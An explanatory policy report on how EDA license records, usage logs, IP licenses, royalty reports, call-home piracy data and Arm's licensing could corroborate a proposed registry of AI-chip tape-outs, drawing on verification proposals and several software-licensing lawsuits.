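# EDA licenses, IP vendors and design-service firms as corroborating records of chip tape-outs

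## Tape-outs, the registry, and the suppliers who see a design first

A tape-out is the release of a finished chip layout to a foundry or a mask shop. The name dates from when engineers delivered layouts on magnetic tape. The mask shop uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most firms that design AI chips own no factory (or "fab") and depend on a foundry to make their chips.

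They also depend on other suppliers much earlier. Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software and hardware that engineers use to design and check chips. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) put EDA at roughly $13 billion a year and named three companies that cover most of the market: Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens. An IP (intellectual property) block is a reusable circuit design, such as a processor core or a memory interface, that its owner licenses to chip designers. A design-service firm does part or all of a chip's design for a customer, and often places the manufacturing order as well. All these companies keep records of what they sold, to whom and when, because they have to send invoices, answer support calls and defend their copyrights.

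The records that suppliers already keep might also help verify an international agreement to limit AI chips. Such an agreement could require states or firms to declare every tape-out of a covered kind in a registry, which is a proposal and does not yet exist. The designers of an undeclared chip would still have needed tools, and probably some licensed blocks, so a supplier's files might point to a tape-out missing from the registry. How well this could work depends on what each supplier learns about a design, and at what stage.

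### One accelerator, from specification to masks

Suppose a company without a fab is designing an AI accelerator, a chip for training and running large neural networks. Its engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many matrix-multiplication units the chip will have, how much memory it will carry, and how fast it must exchange data with the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Outsiders learn little at this point, though the company may ask foundries about prices and HBM makers about supply. If it lacks engineers for the later stages, it will hire a design-service firm, which will then know more than any other supplier about what the chip is for, who wants it and by what date.

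Logic design comes next. Engineers write code in a hardware description language that sets out how data move through the circuit from one clock tick to the next. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) describes a flow in which a tool can generate this code from the specification, with the help of ready-made IP modules. The engineers then simulate the design for months. For a chip of this size, they often rent or buy emulators, cabinets of special hardware that run the unfinished design far faster than software could. The EDA vendor knows from its own sales which tools each customer licensed, how many licenses it took and for how long, and where any emulator was installed. The vendor does not ordinarily know what the customer is designing. The customer normally keeps the usage log, the license server's record of who ran which tool and when.

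IP vendors have more specific information about a design. Our accelerator needs an HBM interface, fast links to neighboring chips and a few small control processors, and the company may license any of these. Some blocks come as code that can be used with any process. Others, usually including HBM interfaces, contain finished layout for one process at one foundry, so the vendor learns the customer's name, the foundry and has a good idea of the kind of chip from the order alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists large HBM capacity and specialized matrix-multiply components among the features by which inspectors could recognize today's AI chips. An order for an HBM interface therefore strongly suggests an AI chip but doesn't prove it, since some network processors also use HBM. The largest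 designers build many such blocks themselves, so IP vendors have no records of those blocks.

Synthesis tools then turn the code into a netlist. *EDATracer* (2026), a paper on analyzing the files that design tools produce, describes the netlist as the exact list of logic gates, registers and connections, and notes that synthesis also yields estimates of power, speed and area. From here on, the design is tied to a particular process. To lay it out, the company needs the foundry's process design kit (PDK), the files that designers use to fit a layout to that process. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, stresses that each kit is specific to a fab and that a design cannot be fabricated without it. Foundries provide their advanced kits under confidentiality agreements, so the foundry has a list of everyone who could be designing for the process long before it receives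 a layout, though the list contains nothing about the designs.

Physical layout turns the netlist into geometry by setting where each gate sits and how each wire runs. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* calls it the most challenging task in chip design, especially on advanced processes. Layout ends in sign-off, the final checks before tape-out. Engineers confirm that signals arrive on time, that the power supply is adequate, that the drawn circuit matches the netlist and that every shape obeys the foundry's rules. The foundry writes those rules for particular checking tools, which makes sign-off hard, though not impossible, to complete with homemade software. IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments have all written their own EDA tools, according to the NSF workshop report, but they wrote them for factories they also owned.

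A burst of sign-off work suggests that a tape-out is weeks away. It does not prove that one happened, because companies run the same checks on designs they later cancel.

At tape-out the designer, or the design-service firm on its behalf, sends the layout file to the foundry, which checks it again and alters it. The foundry adds filler shapes, distorts the patterns to offset optical effects, and sometimes inserts the full layout of an IP block whose owner gave the designer only an outline. A mask shop, which may belong to the foundry or be independent, then writes dozens of masks, each for one patterning step. After that the EDA vendor and the IP vendor have no part in the chip's manufacture, though an IP vendor may later receive a royalty report, the licensee's own statement of how many chips it shipped.

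### What a registry entry would hold, and the violation it is meant to expose

Nobody has drafted the form for a registry entry. A workable entry would presumably name the designer, the foundry and plant, the process and the date, and include a cryptographic hash of the layout file. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files produce the same string, and changing even one bit produces a different one. An inspector at the foundry could therefore confirm that the file in production matches the registered one, without the registry revealing anything about the design.

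The registry's rules would have to specify which version of a design to hash, because the file the designer sends differs from the data that drive the mask writer. Designers also correct faults by replacing a few masks and keeping the rest, and each correction yields a new hash for what is commercially the same chip. A hash also doesn't show what the chip does, so someone could dishonestly register a correct hash with a false description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among its field's unsolved problems the closely related task of determining whether a scanned hardware layout matches the code that supposedly produced it.

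The rules would also have to define which designs are covered. Scher and colleagues say in their draft agreement that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they measure the total computing capacity of a cluster instead. A tape-out registry can't do that, because no cluster exists at tape-out. Either the registry covers every design on an advanced process, or somebody must judge whether each layout is covered.

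The violation here is an undeclared tape-out, in which a covered design goes to masks and into production without being entered in the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because they are too large and complex to build in secret. Scher and colleagues likewise judge the supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate", though they note that China has an emerging one of its own. If that is right, a cheat has good reason to use a fab that inspectors already know. Such a fab makes many customers' designs, including phone processors, on the same equipment, so one more product in the queue might not attract attention.

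Supplier records cannot reveal extra wafers made from a declared mask set. Once the masks exist, the foundry can print a thousand wafers or ten thousand without running a new design tool or licensing a new block, so the upstream records don't change. Royalty reports do count chips, but the licensee writes them, and a licensee that hides wafers will also leave those chips out of its reports.

The draft agreement of Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators outside monitored facilities, and one undeclared wafer would yield enough chips to exceed that limit. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimeters, so by the usual geometric estimate a standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 60 of them. Even if two in three were faulty, about 20 would work. The chips would still need packaging and HBM, and an inspector would have to catch them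 at those stages or on the factory floor.

### What published proposals would monitor

Proposals for verifying AI agreements cover chip production at length, but almost all of that coverage concerns the factory and what leaves it. Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring of chip production "will start with fabrication", which comes after design. Monitoring then follows the chips through testing, packaging and assembly until they are in a declared facility, and any plant where such tracking is not feasible must stop making AI chips.

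*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending inspectors into fabs to determine how many chips are being made and what kind. The inspectors could bound output from floor area or the number of lithography machines, and could take sample chips midway through production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds inventory audits and a check for unauthorized production. It also proposes a supply-chain registry, but that registry lists production facilities. Its other registry lists finished chips by owner and location. The sources it cites for that idea include *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a scheme for verifying rules on large training runs.

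The closest thing to a tape-out registry is one example in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), in which inspectors at a fab might check that it makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or that it manufactures only authorized designs. The first check would address extra wafers. The second requires a list of authorized designs, which a registry would supply, though the example leaves open how the list would be compiled or how anyone would notice an omission.

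Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to evaluate chip designs and compare a few randomly chosen chips with the intended design. Their aim is to confirm that, if an agreement relies on monitoring features inside the chip, nobody has built in a way around them. Such an evaluation starts with a design that someone has handed over, so it would miss an undeclared one.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and sorted their policies into categories. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include production tracking and three include fab inspections. No category covers the records of EDA vendors, IP vendors or design-service firms. This is decent evidence of a gap, but not conclusive, because the categories are broad and one proposal alone lists up to a hundred policies.

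One of the 28 mechanisms in Scher (2026) for verifying limits on AI research is collaboration with the EDA vendors Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to ensure that nobody uses their tools in breach of the agreement. The vendors and the foundries that issue PDKs would help restrict the tools to legitimate organizations doing permitted work. Scher regards this as relevant only where an agreement restricts research into better AI chips. The mechanism controls who may design chips, but it does not compare the vendors' past records with a list of declared tape-outs, and neither does any other proposal described here.

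Using supplier records to corroborate a registry is therefore an inference from how the industry already works, not a published scheme. In related proposals, Wasil and colleagues suggest customs data and financial intelligence as ways to notice undeclared activity, and Scher and colleagues would let states trace existing chips through distributors' sales records. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists procurement monitoring among the nuclear methods that reach beyond declared facilities. Such methods would be useful because, as Baker recounts, nuclear nonproliferation inspections at first concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

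A second reason is that physical inspection has limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection of fabs and data centers as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Records accumulate between visits, and inspectors could use them to decide which fab to visit and which customer's lots to ask about, if they had a lawful way to read them.

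### How many tape-outs there are

According to its company profile, TSMC made 11,878 products for 522 customers in 2024. That count is only a rough guide to the number of tape-outs that year, because many of the products were taped out years earlier, and a year's tape-outs also include test chips and corrected versions that never become separate products. Processes of seven nanometers and below brought in 69 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2024, but their share of designs must be far smaller, because advanced wafers cost much more and a single phone processor can require a huge number of them.

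If the registry covered only AI accelerators, it would include a small share of all chip designs. Scher and colleagues say that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. They also say most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants support. Their draft defines an "advanced computer chip" as anything at 28 nanometers or better. A registry of all such chips would be much longer, and most of its entries would have nothing to do with AI.

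The customer count is the closest of these figures to a number of design firms, but it can understate that number because a design-service firm that orders for ten clients can appear in a foundry's books as one customer. The name on the manufacturing order for those chips may differ from the name on the tool licenses.

The records that could bear on one tape-out, roughly in the order in which they arise, are these:

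| Record | Holder | Design stage | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and work files | Design-service firm | Any stage from specification to tape-out | The customer, the chip's purpose and the schedule |
| Tool licenses and emulator deliveries | EDA vendor | Logic design onward | That a named customer could design a chip of a certain complexity |
| Usage log | Usually the customer | Logic design to sign-off | Which tools ran, on which machine and when |
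| IP license and delivery | IP vendor | Logic design and layout | The customer, the block and often the foundry process |
| PDK agreement | Foundry | Before physical layout | Who could design for a given process |
| Layout file, with any IP tags (text labels that identify licensed blocks) | Designer and foundry | Tape-out | The design itself, and some of the blocks in it |
| Mask order | Foundry or mask shop | Mask making | That a layout went beyond design toward manufacture |
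| Royalty report | IP vendor, from the licensee's figures | After manufacture | How many chips the licensee says it shipped |

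## License files, usage logs and other records held by EDA vendors

EDA vendors license their tools rather than selling them, so they need to control who runs each tool and how many people run it at once. These controls produce the vendor's license records and the customer's usage log. The usage log is far more informative about a possible tape-out.

### From contract to running tool

A customer first signs a contract. At Synopsys this is an umbrella agreement under which the customer takes licenses for particular tools, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation*. Synopsys also requires a license key file, which lists the customer's name, the licensed products and the maximum number of simultaneous users. The name can be false, as when Cadence sold tools to a Chinese military university under an alias, according to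 the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc.*

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a similar licensing system at Cadence in *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Yunjing Intelligent Innovation (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd* (2026), based on Cadence's complaint. The customer installs a program called the Cadence License Manager, typically on one of its own servers, and loads the license file into it. Cadence generates the file for that server's HostID, an identifier for the machine, so the file works only there. Cadence therefore has a record linking a named customer to a particular server.

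When an engineer opens a tool, it requests a license from the license server. If one is free, the server grants it and counts it as in use until the tool returns it. A customer that has paid for four copies of Allegro, Cadence's circuit-board design tool, can run four at a time, whoever the users are. The server can log each request, grant and return. Nobody has to state which chip the work is for. Once the license file is in place, the server can ordinarily do all this without contacting the vendor.

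### What the license server logs

Many engineering software companies use Revenera's FlexNet Publisher for licensing. Synopsys hosts the *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* on its website. The manual for Altair's license-tracking tool, Monitor, includes a sample record from a Cadence license server. In it, a user named bob, on a machine named lnxws1, had been running version 7.000 of the circuit simulator Spectre since 12:34 on Friday, June 20.

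A FlexNet server can write two kinds of log, one of which, the debug log, is always produced, according to *The Debug Log File*, a chapter from an older edition of the manual. Each time a user takes a license, returns one or fails to get one, the server writes a line with the product, the user, the number of licenses and the time of day, but not the date. The chapter advises administrators to archive or delete old output as its value declines, and they can also limit which events the server records. Altair's *Enable FlexNet Publisher Debug Logs* explains that one part of the server supplies the date stamps and another supplies the license activity, so a file with only the license activity could be hard to date.

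The report log is better suited to an inspector. Revenera's *Report Log File* describes the log's contents as compressed and authenticated, which should make them harder to alter unnoticed. But the server writes this log only after an administrator turns it on. Revenera warns that the server also overwrites the log every time it starts, unless the administrator puts a plus sign before the file's location. Another setting replaces user names with hashes. An honest company may never have turned on its report log, so a missing one is weak evidence that the company is hiding something. An agreement that relied on these logs would have to require them in advance.

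A project's license use is spread across several logs. Flexera's *Enabling Report Logging* says each report log must contain data from a single vendor's license program on a single machine. Design teams often mix suppliers, perhaps laying out a chip with Cadence's tools and checking it with Siemens's. The layout work and the final checks would then appear in different logs, and an inspector would have to combine these with any logs from other offices.

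Altair's Monitor collects such records for the customer. For each license in use, it can list the product, user, machine, software version, number of licenses and how long the user has had them. For Cadence and Synopsys tools, it can also list the process ID. The project field is useful only if the customer has set up project labels, such as the manual's example, "big_usb_chip". By default, a label applies to everything the user runs on that machine for the next four hours. The customer can choose any label, so work on an AI accelerator could be recorded under the name of a USB chip.

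Even a log that hasn't been tampered with needs some interpretation. Some vendors sell general-purpose tokens that several tools can draw on, so the log may show how many tokens a user took but not which tool ran. Altair also warns that FlexNet's status command sometimes reports false start times, so Monitor records when it first detected each license in use. A license held for weeks may belong to a forgotten session rather than to weeks of work.

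The information divides between the customer and the vendor roughly as follows:

| Information | On the customer's machines | At the EDA vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, products, number of simultaneous users, server's HostID | In the license file and contract | Yes, since the vendor issues the license |
| Who ran which tool, on which machine and when | In the usage log, if the customer keeps it | Not ordinarily, unless the customer hands over the log |
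| Refused requests for a license | In the usage log, if the customer keeps it | Not ordinarily |
| Project name | Only if the customer sets one | Only if the customer mentions it |
| Downloads and support requests | Perhaps in email | Yes, with dates |
| Use with counterfeit license keys | Sometimes recoverable from disks | Machine, network and user identifiers, if the machine can reach the internet |

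Cadence's standard agreement narrows this gap a little by requiring users to keep "full and accurate records" of authorized use and allowing Cadence to audit them, according to the District Court's *Yunjing* ruling. The audit is meant to check whether the customer paid for everything it used, so a customer with all the necessary licenses could pass even if it had not declared a chip.

### Months of layout, then a burst of checks

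Suppose an inspector has obtained the complete usage log of the company designing the AI accelerator. From February to August, about 30 people use layout tools on most working days. In early September, the number of licenses in use for design-rule checking, which tests the layout against the foundry's rules, climbs from 10 to 150. The checks run day and night, and the log shows many refused requests because the company has run out of licenses. Timing and power checks also increase. In the last week of September, all these checks stop, and only five people are still using the layout tools.

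The most likely explanation is a tape-out at the end of September. Seven months of layout by 30 people is a serious project. A team checking a full chip splits the job across many processors, which uses many licenses at once. The refusals also suggest a close deadline, since a company plans its license purchases around routine work and tends to run short at such times. The sudden stop fits a team that has sent off its layout and moved on.

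It also fits a team whose project has just been canceled. The company might instead have made a test chip that the registry does not cover, or finished a large block for use in a later chip. If two projects overlapped, the September checks might belong to a different design from the one that occupied the layout team all year. User names could help separate the two projects, unless the company hashed them.

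The log probably won't show the manufacturing process either. The tool reads the foundry's rules from a file in the PDK, and the license server can work without a record of which file an engineer loaded. If a vendor sells support for advanced processes as a separate option, a logged request for that option would narrow the possibilities. Otherwise the inspector would need the PDK agreement or the rule files themselves.

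The log is weakest on whether anyone ordered masks, because sending a layout to a foundry is a file transfer and doesn't require an EDA license. If several of the same engineers return to the layout tools for a few weeks the following spring and then run another short burst of checks, they may be correcting faults they found in the first chips. This would suggest that the September layout was manufactured, but it wouldn't prove it, because engineers also revive canceled designs.

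### Licenses bought in pools, and tape-outs that vendors advertise

Without the usage log, the vendor sees much less of this. Large customers usually sign multi-year contracts for a company-wide pool of licenses. A license file limits how many people can use a tool at once, but not how many designs they work on. The same 150 checking licenses could serve one very large chip or a dozen small ones over the life of the contract. A company may also renew early because it was offered a discount, or buy more licenses because it hired more engineers. The vendor can therefore infer from an increase in licenses that a customer's design capacity has grown, but not much about any one chip.

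A newcomer's order is easier to interpret. According to the allegations in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc., et al.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the networking company Ubiquiti approached Synopsys in September 2013. Ubiquiti's project lead said that the company planned to build a chip-design team at its US headquarters and wanted 21 licenses, with start dates between November and the following June. A vendor that receives such a request knows there is a new design team, roughly how large it will be and when it expects to need each tool. Synopsys alleges that the project lead's statements were false when made, so an inspector could not take a customer's account of its plans at face value.

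Synopsys and Cadence advertise how many chips their customers have taped out with particular tools. These counts can't come from license files, which have no field for tape-outs, and customers usually keep the usage logs. The counts most likely come from the vendors' own staff. Vendors send engineers to help important customers through the last weeks of a design, and those engineers would know when a layout went to the foundry. Salespeople also ask customers for successes to publicize.

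If so, a vendor's internal messages and sales records may contain more direct evidence of tape-outs, including dates, project code names and processes, than its licensing database does. The published totals would still be a poor check on a registry because they don't identify the chips, and a vendor has no reason to hear about every customer's tape-outs. A company hiding a tape-out would presumably not offer it to the vendor for a press release.

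### Downloads, support requests and hardware

Vendors also hold records that customers create by using their services. The same order in the Ubiquiti case lists several, again from Synopsys's allegations. Ubiquiti's Hong Kong affiliate downloaded software and installation files on April 16 and May 19, 2014. On May 19, one of the affiliate's employees also emailed customer support for help and mentioned a deadline. Some months earlier, Ubiquiti's project lead had asked Synopsys to change the HostID in a temporary license to a different computer's. Synopsys had also issued a 90-day trial license for two computers in San Jose, so Synopsys had a location as well as a name.

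Support requests could be especially revealing. A customer whose tool crashes during final checks may have to send the vendor an error report or part of the design so the vendor can reproduce the fault. That material could identify the manufacturing process and show how close the team is to tape-out. But companies normally remove confidential details first, and a team that wants to hide its work can try to fix the fault itself.

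Emulators are large, expensive machines that the vendor installs and usually repairs under a maintenance contract, so the vendor knows where each one is and how large a design it can hold. A startup that installs enough emulation capacity for tens of billions of logic gates is designing something much more complex than a simple controller. Unlike software, an emulator can't be copied. However, emulator records are evidence only of an early stage of a project, often many months before tape-out, and a customer can use the same machine for one design after another. Small teams may instead test their designs on boards of reprogrammable chips, which they can buy from ordinary distributors.

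If an EDA vendor hosts its tools in the cloud and charges by the hour, it has to meter each session for billing, so it holds the usage log. If the customer instead rents ordinary cloud servers and installs its own license server on them, the customer keeps the log, although the cloud company will know how much computing it sold. A designer planning an undeclared tape-out could avoid leaving these records with either company by running the tools on its own computers.

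Mask-preparation software is used closer to manufacturing than any of the designer's tools. Foundries and mask shops license it to make optical corrections to a layout and convert the result into a format the mask writer can read. Siemens and Synopsys both sell it. A production run normally begins only after a layout has arrived, so the foundry's usage log should contain traces of an undeclared tape-out even if the designer used its own unlicensed tools.

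Those traces would be hard to pick out at a busy foundry, which uses the same pool of licenses to process layouts from hundreds of customers and also reruns old layouts when it adjusts a process. The records might be more useful at a small fab. If it declared two tape-outs a year but had licensed enough mask-preparation capacity for fifty, an inspector would have a good reason to ask for its job records. The inspector would have to get these from the fab, because the vendor's files would show only the licensed capacity.

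### Call-home data and the three lawsuits

Synopsys and Cadence do receive information directly from customers' computers in one situation, when features built into their software detect signs of unlicensed use and send back identifying details. Lawyers refer to these details as call-home or phone-home data. Three lawsuits show what the vendors can learn this way, though none ended in a trial that tested the data.

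In the first case, Synopsys sued Ubiquiti and claimed that its data showed over 39,000 uses of its software with counterfeit license keys. The software reported the user name and each computer's network address, host name and MAC address (an identifier for its network hardware). The court's order lists at least 15 names in the data, some of which matched employees.

Magistrate Judge Beeler (2018) had to decide in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* whether Synopsys could seek evidence from Ubiquiti's computers in Taiwan. Only 626 of the reported uses came from US network addresses, and nearly all the others came from Taiwan. Ubiquiti argued that these had therefore taken place abroad. But its employees could log in to the Taiwanese servers from elsewhere, and the parties agreed that at least one had done so from the United States. During a remote login, the software reported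 the server's identifiers, not those of the employee's computer. Beeler ruled that the Taiwanese machines were not automatically exempt from such requests. She did not rule on whether the alleged uses had occurred.

A registry could use call-home data to locate a server and still not know where the design team is. A state could host the server for engineers in another country, and either state might be responsible for declaring the chip.

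The data can also arrive too late. Synopsys alleges that the unlicensed use began in early 2014 and says it discovered the use in March 2016. Two years is enough time to lay out a chip, tape it out and begin production. Law360's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2018) reported that in October 2018 Synopsys accused Ubiquiti of destroying tens of thousands of relevant files, and that Ubiquiti replied that the destruction was unintentional. The case ended on January 24, 2019, without a court determining whether the figure of 39,000 was right, when the U.S. District Court's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* (2019) dismissed the claims and ordered entry of a judgment and permanent injunction that Synopsys and the Ubiquiti companies had agreed on.

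Sunlune, the defendant in the second case, was a California chip-design company with a valid but limited license from Synopsys. Synopsys's data indicated over 11,000 uses with counterfeit keys, under seven user names. The products included IC Compiler II, a layout tool that Sunlune had not licensed. This is about as close as call-home data comes to evidence of a tape-out, because it connects a known chip designer with a tool for physical layout. It doesn't identify a chip, a process or a foundry.

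An expert for Synopsys later examined copies of Sunlune's disks and found more than 15,000 uses, about a quarter of which were not in the call-home count. Some of these extra uses may date from the three months or so that Sunlune continued its unlicensed use after Synopsys sued in January 2024, so the difference does not show that the call-home data missed a quarter of the uses. The expert also concluded that Sunlune had destroyed evidence. *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation* (2024), a case summary by Midpage, dates the judgment to November 15, 2024. The court awarded $27.5 million, the statutory maximum of $2,500 for each of 11,000 uses. It was a default judgment because Sunlune never appeared through a lawyer as the court required, so the court accepted Synopsys's account of the violations without a contest over the facts.

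The largest count comes from the third case. Cadence says that five related Chinese companies, led by Yunjing, used its software without authorization over 200,000 times between January 2022 and July 2025. Its data contain at least 80 user names linked to email accounts at the companies' domain. When the court refused to dismiss the case on March 17, 2026, it took Cadence's plausible allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that the uses took place. The companies submitted a sworn statement that their policies prohibit unlicensed software.

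The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains that Yunjing makes robot vacuum cleaners. These need circuit boards, which Cadence's products can be used to design as well as chips, so the 200,000 detected uses may not correspond to any tape-out. Users may not be manufacturers at all. Synopsys traced alleged unlicensed use at the University of Rhode Island by user name and MAC address, and in its *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* against the university, it asked to copy the disks of the machines concerned.

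The number of uses is also a poor guide to the amount of design work. Yunjing's uses average two or three per user name per working day, as one would expect from people opening a program in the morning and again after lunch. Sunlune's 11,000 uses come to nearly 1,600 per user name, and Synopsys's expert placed the vast majority of Sunlune's violations in a single month, which looks more like scripts starting a tool repeatedly. An inspector would learn more from which tools ran, and in what order, than from how many times they ran.

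The most serious limitation for a registry is that the vendors designed these systems to catch people who do not pay. If a company licenses every tool it uses and tapes out an AI chip without declaring it, its license checks succeed, the piracy detection finds nothing, and the evidence stays in the company's own usage log. Call-home data could reveal an unknown design team using unlicensed tools, but it would probably miss a well-known customer with valid licenses.

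### Machines kept off the internet

Call-home data also requires an internet connection. Yunjing and its affiliates told the court that the Cadence software on their machines could be installed and used without one. If that is correct, an isolated computer could run the software for years without the vendor learning of it. The lawsuits cannot show how common this is, because vendors sue only the users they detect. The 200,000 reports from Yunjing, however, show that its machines stayed connected for three and a half years, even though Cadence had been writing to the company about the problem since at least 2024.

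A government-backed project trying to hide an AI chip would probably be more careful. Chip companies already isolate some design networks to protect their trade secrets, so a disconnected network would not look suspicious by itself. A single mistake might still expose the project, such as an engineer opening a tool on a laptop at home. How much the vendor learned would depend on whether the software had stored earlier events and could send them once it was online.

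Isolation interferes less with the vendor's ordinary business records. A licensed customer has to obtain its license file, even if an employee carries it into the building on a disk, and the vendor will have a record of the contract and the HostID. FlexNet can also lend a license to a computer that then leaves the network for a while. The server would record the loan, though perhaps not each session during it. Only a team that is both unlicensed and offline would leave the vendor with neither kind of record, and the vendor would have difficulty closing that gap.

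When a foundry revises its PDK as a process matures, it sends the update to the designer, and the EDA vendor need not be told. The designer's computer can read the new files offline. However, the new kit may require a newer version of the design tools. A team with an old unlicensed copy would then have to find a newer one, which gives it another chance to make a mistake.

The kit update would become a real check if the foundry refused to release it until the EDA vendor had confirmed that the designer held valid licenses. An honest foundry could do this fairly easily, and doing so would catch designers who had deceived it. A foundry that was helping to conceal the tape-out could release the kit without the vendor's confirmation.

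## IP licenses, royalty reports and tags in the chip layout

An EDA license can be used to design many chips, whereas an IP block becomes part of a specific chip. IP vendors often charge per project or per chip sold, so they have a financial reason to find out which designs reach production. Since 2000, they have also had a standard way to tag their blocks so that a foundry can identify them in a finished layout.

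### What one IP sale leaves on file

The company designing the AI accelerator might license an HBM interface. Vendors often license such a block for one chip project on one process and charge again for the next, so besides the foundry and the process, the contract may give the project's code name.

The vendor then delivers the design files, usually through a website that records who downloaded which version and when. eeNews Europe, an electronics news site, notes that a block's owner normally loses control of it after delivering it as readable code. A customer could copy the block into a second chip without placing a second order, and the delivery record would not show it. Support requests may supply some of the missing information. An HBM interface is hard to connect correctly, so the vendor's engineers may review the customer's layout around it shortly before tape-out and would then know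 roughly when tape-out was due.

Some contracts make a fee due at tape-out. The vendor's invoice then records the customer, the block and the date, and few ordinary business records come closer to a registry entry. But the vendor usually relies on the customer to report the tape-out. A company hiding a chip would have to either pay the fee, which leaves a record, or deceive the vendor as well as the registry.

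Royalty reports come much later. If the accelerator tapes out in September 2027, the first chips might arrive early in 2028. After tests and corrections, the company might start shipping in volume that autumn. Licensees typically report after the end of each quarter, so the vendor would receive the first figures in early 2029, some 16 months after tape-out. There may be no royalty report for an HBM interface, because vendors of interface blocks mostly charge up front. Royalties are more common for processor cores.

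### Arm's licenses

The best-documented example is Arm, a British company whose processor designs are in nearly all smartphones. Its customers typically sign multi-year licenses and owe a royalty on every chip that contains Arm's products, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Royalties brought in $2.6 billion and licensing $2.3 billion in the year to March 2026, according to heise online's *ARM*.

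Some types of license reveal more about a chip than others. Arm Total Access is a subscription to most of Arm's catalog. Arm had 56 of these licenses on March 31, 2026, up from 44 a year earlier. A subscriber can start another chip without another purchase, so the new chip may leave no trace in Arm's contract files, as with a pool of EDA licenses.

Arm Flexible Access is a cheaper plan for companies that want to experiment with a selection of blocks. It has 329 licenses, up from 314. Licensees pay a license fee at tape-out, and only for the blocks in the final design. This gives Arm a dated record of each reported tape-out, but mostly from small companies and start-ups. A company with the money to build a large AI chip is more likely to have Total Access.

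A third option is an architecture license, under which a customer uses Arm's instruction set (the basic commands a processor understands) but designs its own cores. Arm delivers no core design, so its delivery records contain nothing about the chip.

At the other extreme, Arm sells compute subsystems, which combine its cores with other blocks in a largely finished design. Smith and Cutress (2025), in *Arm 2026 Q1 Financials*, counted 16 such licenses at 10 companies in mid-2025. Arm sorted them by market, with nine for consumer devices, six for infrastructure and one for cars, so it evidently knows what kind of chip each customer intends to make.

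An inspector could read Arm's 385 Total Access and Flexible Access contracts in a few weeks, although these do not include every older agreement still in force. The contracts would show which companies could make an Arm-based chip but not which had done so, because most customers have no obligation to design, manufacture or sell anything with Arm's products, according to Arm's annual filing with US regulators, *Form 20-F* (2025).

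Arm says customers also regularly give it details of their future products that no contract contains. These details might reveal a planned chip years ahead. This source may become less useful, because Arm announced its own data-center processor, the Arm AGI CPU, in March 2026 and now warns that customers who see Arm as a competitor may withhold their plans.

The company on the license may not be the one that finishes the chip. Qualcomm acquired Nuvia, a start-up with an Arm architecture license, so an inspector looking for Nuvia's tape-outs would have needed to check under Qualcomm's name. Arm terminated Nuvia's license in March 2022 because Arm had not consented to its transfer, then sued to make both companies destroy the technology Nuvia had developed. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm's own license covered some of the disputed technology. The court later ruled for Qualcomm on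 the remaining issue too, and Arm has appealed.

### What Arm can see through Arm China

Arm has less direct information about Chinese customers because nearly all of its Chinese revenue comes through Arm China, a separate company with exclusive rights to sublicense certain Arm designs in China. Arm China was Arm's largest customer in the year to March 2025, at 17 percent of revenue.

Arm does not control Arm China. A company controlled by SoftBank, Arm's controlling shareholder, holds about 48 percent of Arm China. The investment firm HOPU indirectly holds about 35 percent, and other Chinese parties hold the rest. Arm's indirect interest is 4.8 percent. SoftBank's side appoints a minority of the directors, including Arm's chief executive, but Arm has no right to a seat.

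Arm says Arm China calculates its payments to Arm from its own financial information. Arm checks whether the figures are reasonable and has the right to audit. It has had trouble getting timely and accurate information, and though it believes it has resolved the causes, it doesn't guarantee that the trouble won't return. Arm China also runs its own computer systems and stores customer data on them.

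A royalty figure for a Chinese chip can therefore depend on two companies' honesty. The chip's designer reports its shipments to Arm China, and Arm China reports to Arm what it owes. Arm might notice if the totals looked wrong, but a few thousand missing AI chips would be hard to spot among all the chips that go into China's phones and appliances. SoftBank's directors would presumably see Arm China's accounts and major decisions, but not individual customers' designs. An inspector who wanted contracts, delivery records and project names would do better to ask Arm China, but that would require China's cooperation.

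Export controls create a separate record for Arm's most powerful cores. Arm says its Neoverse V series meets or exceeds US and UK performance thresholds, so it needs export licenses before delivering these cores to customers in China. A license application would normally tell a government who the customer is and how they intend to use the cores. There may be few applications, since Arm says it has met Chinese demand with cores below the thresholds.

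Arm China may also develop its own products, provided they aren't microprocessor cores. If it designed a block for AI calculations and licensed it to a Chinese chip company, Arm might have no record of the license.

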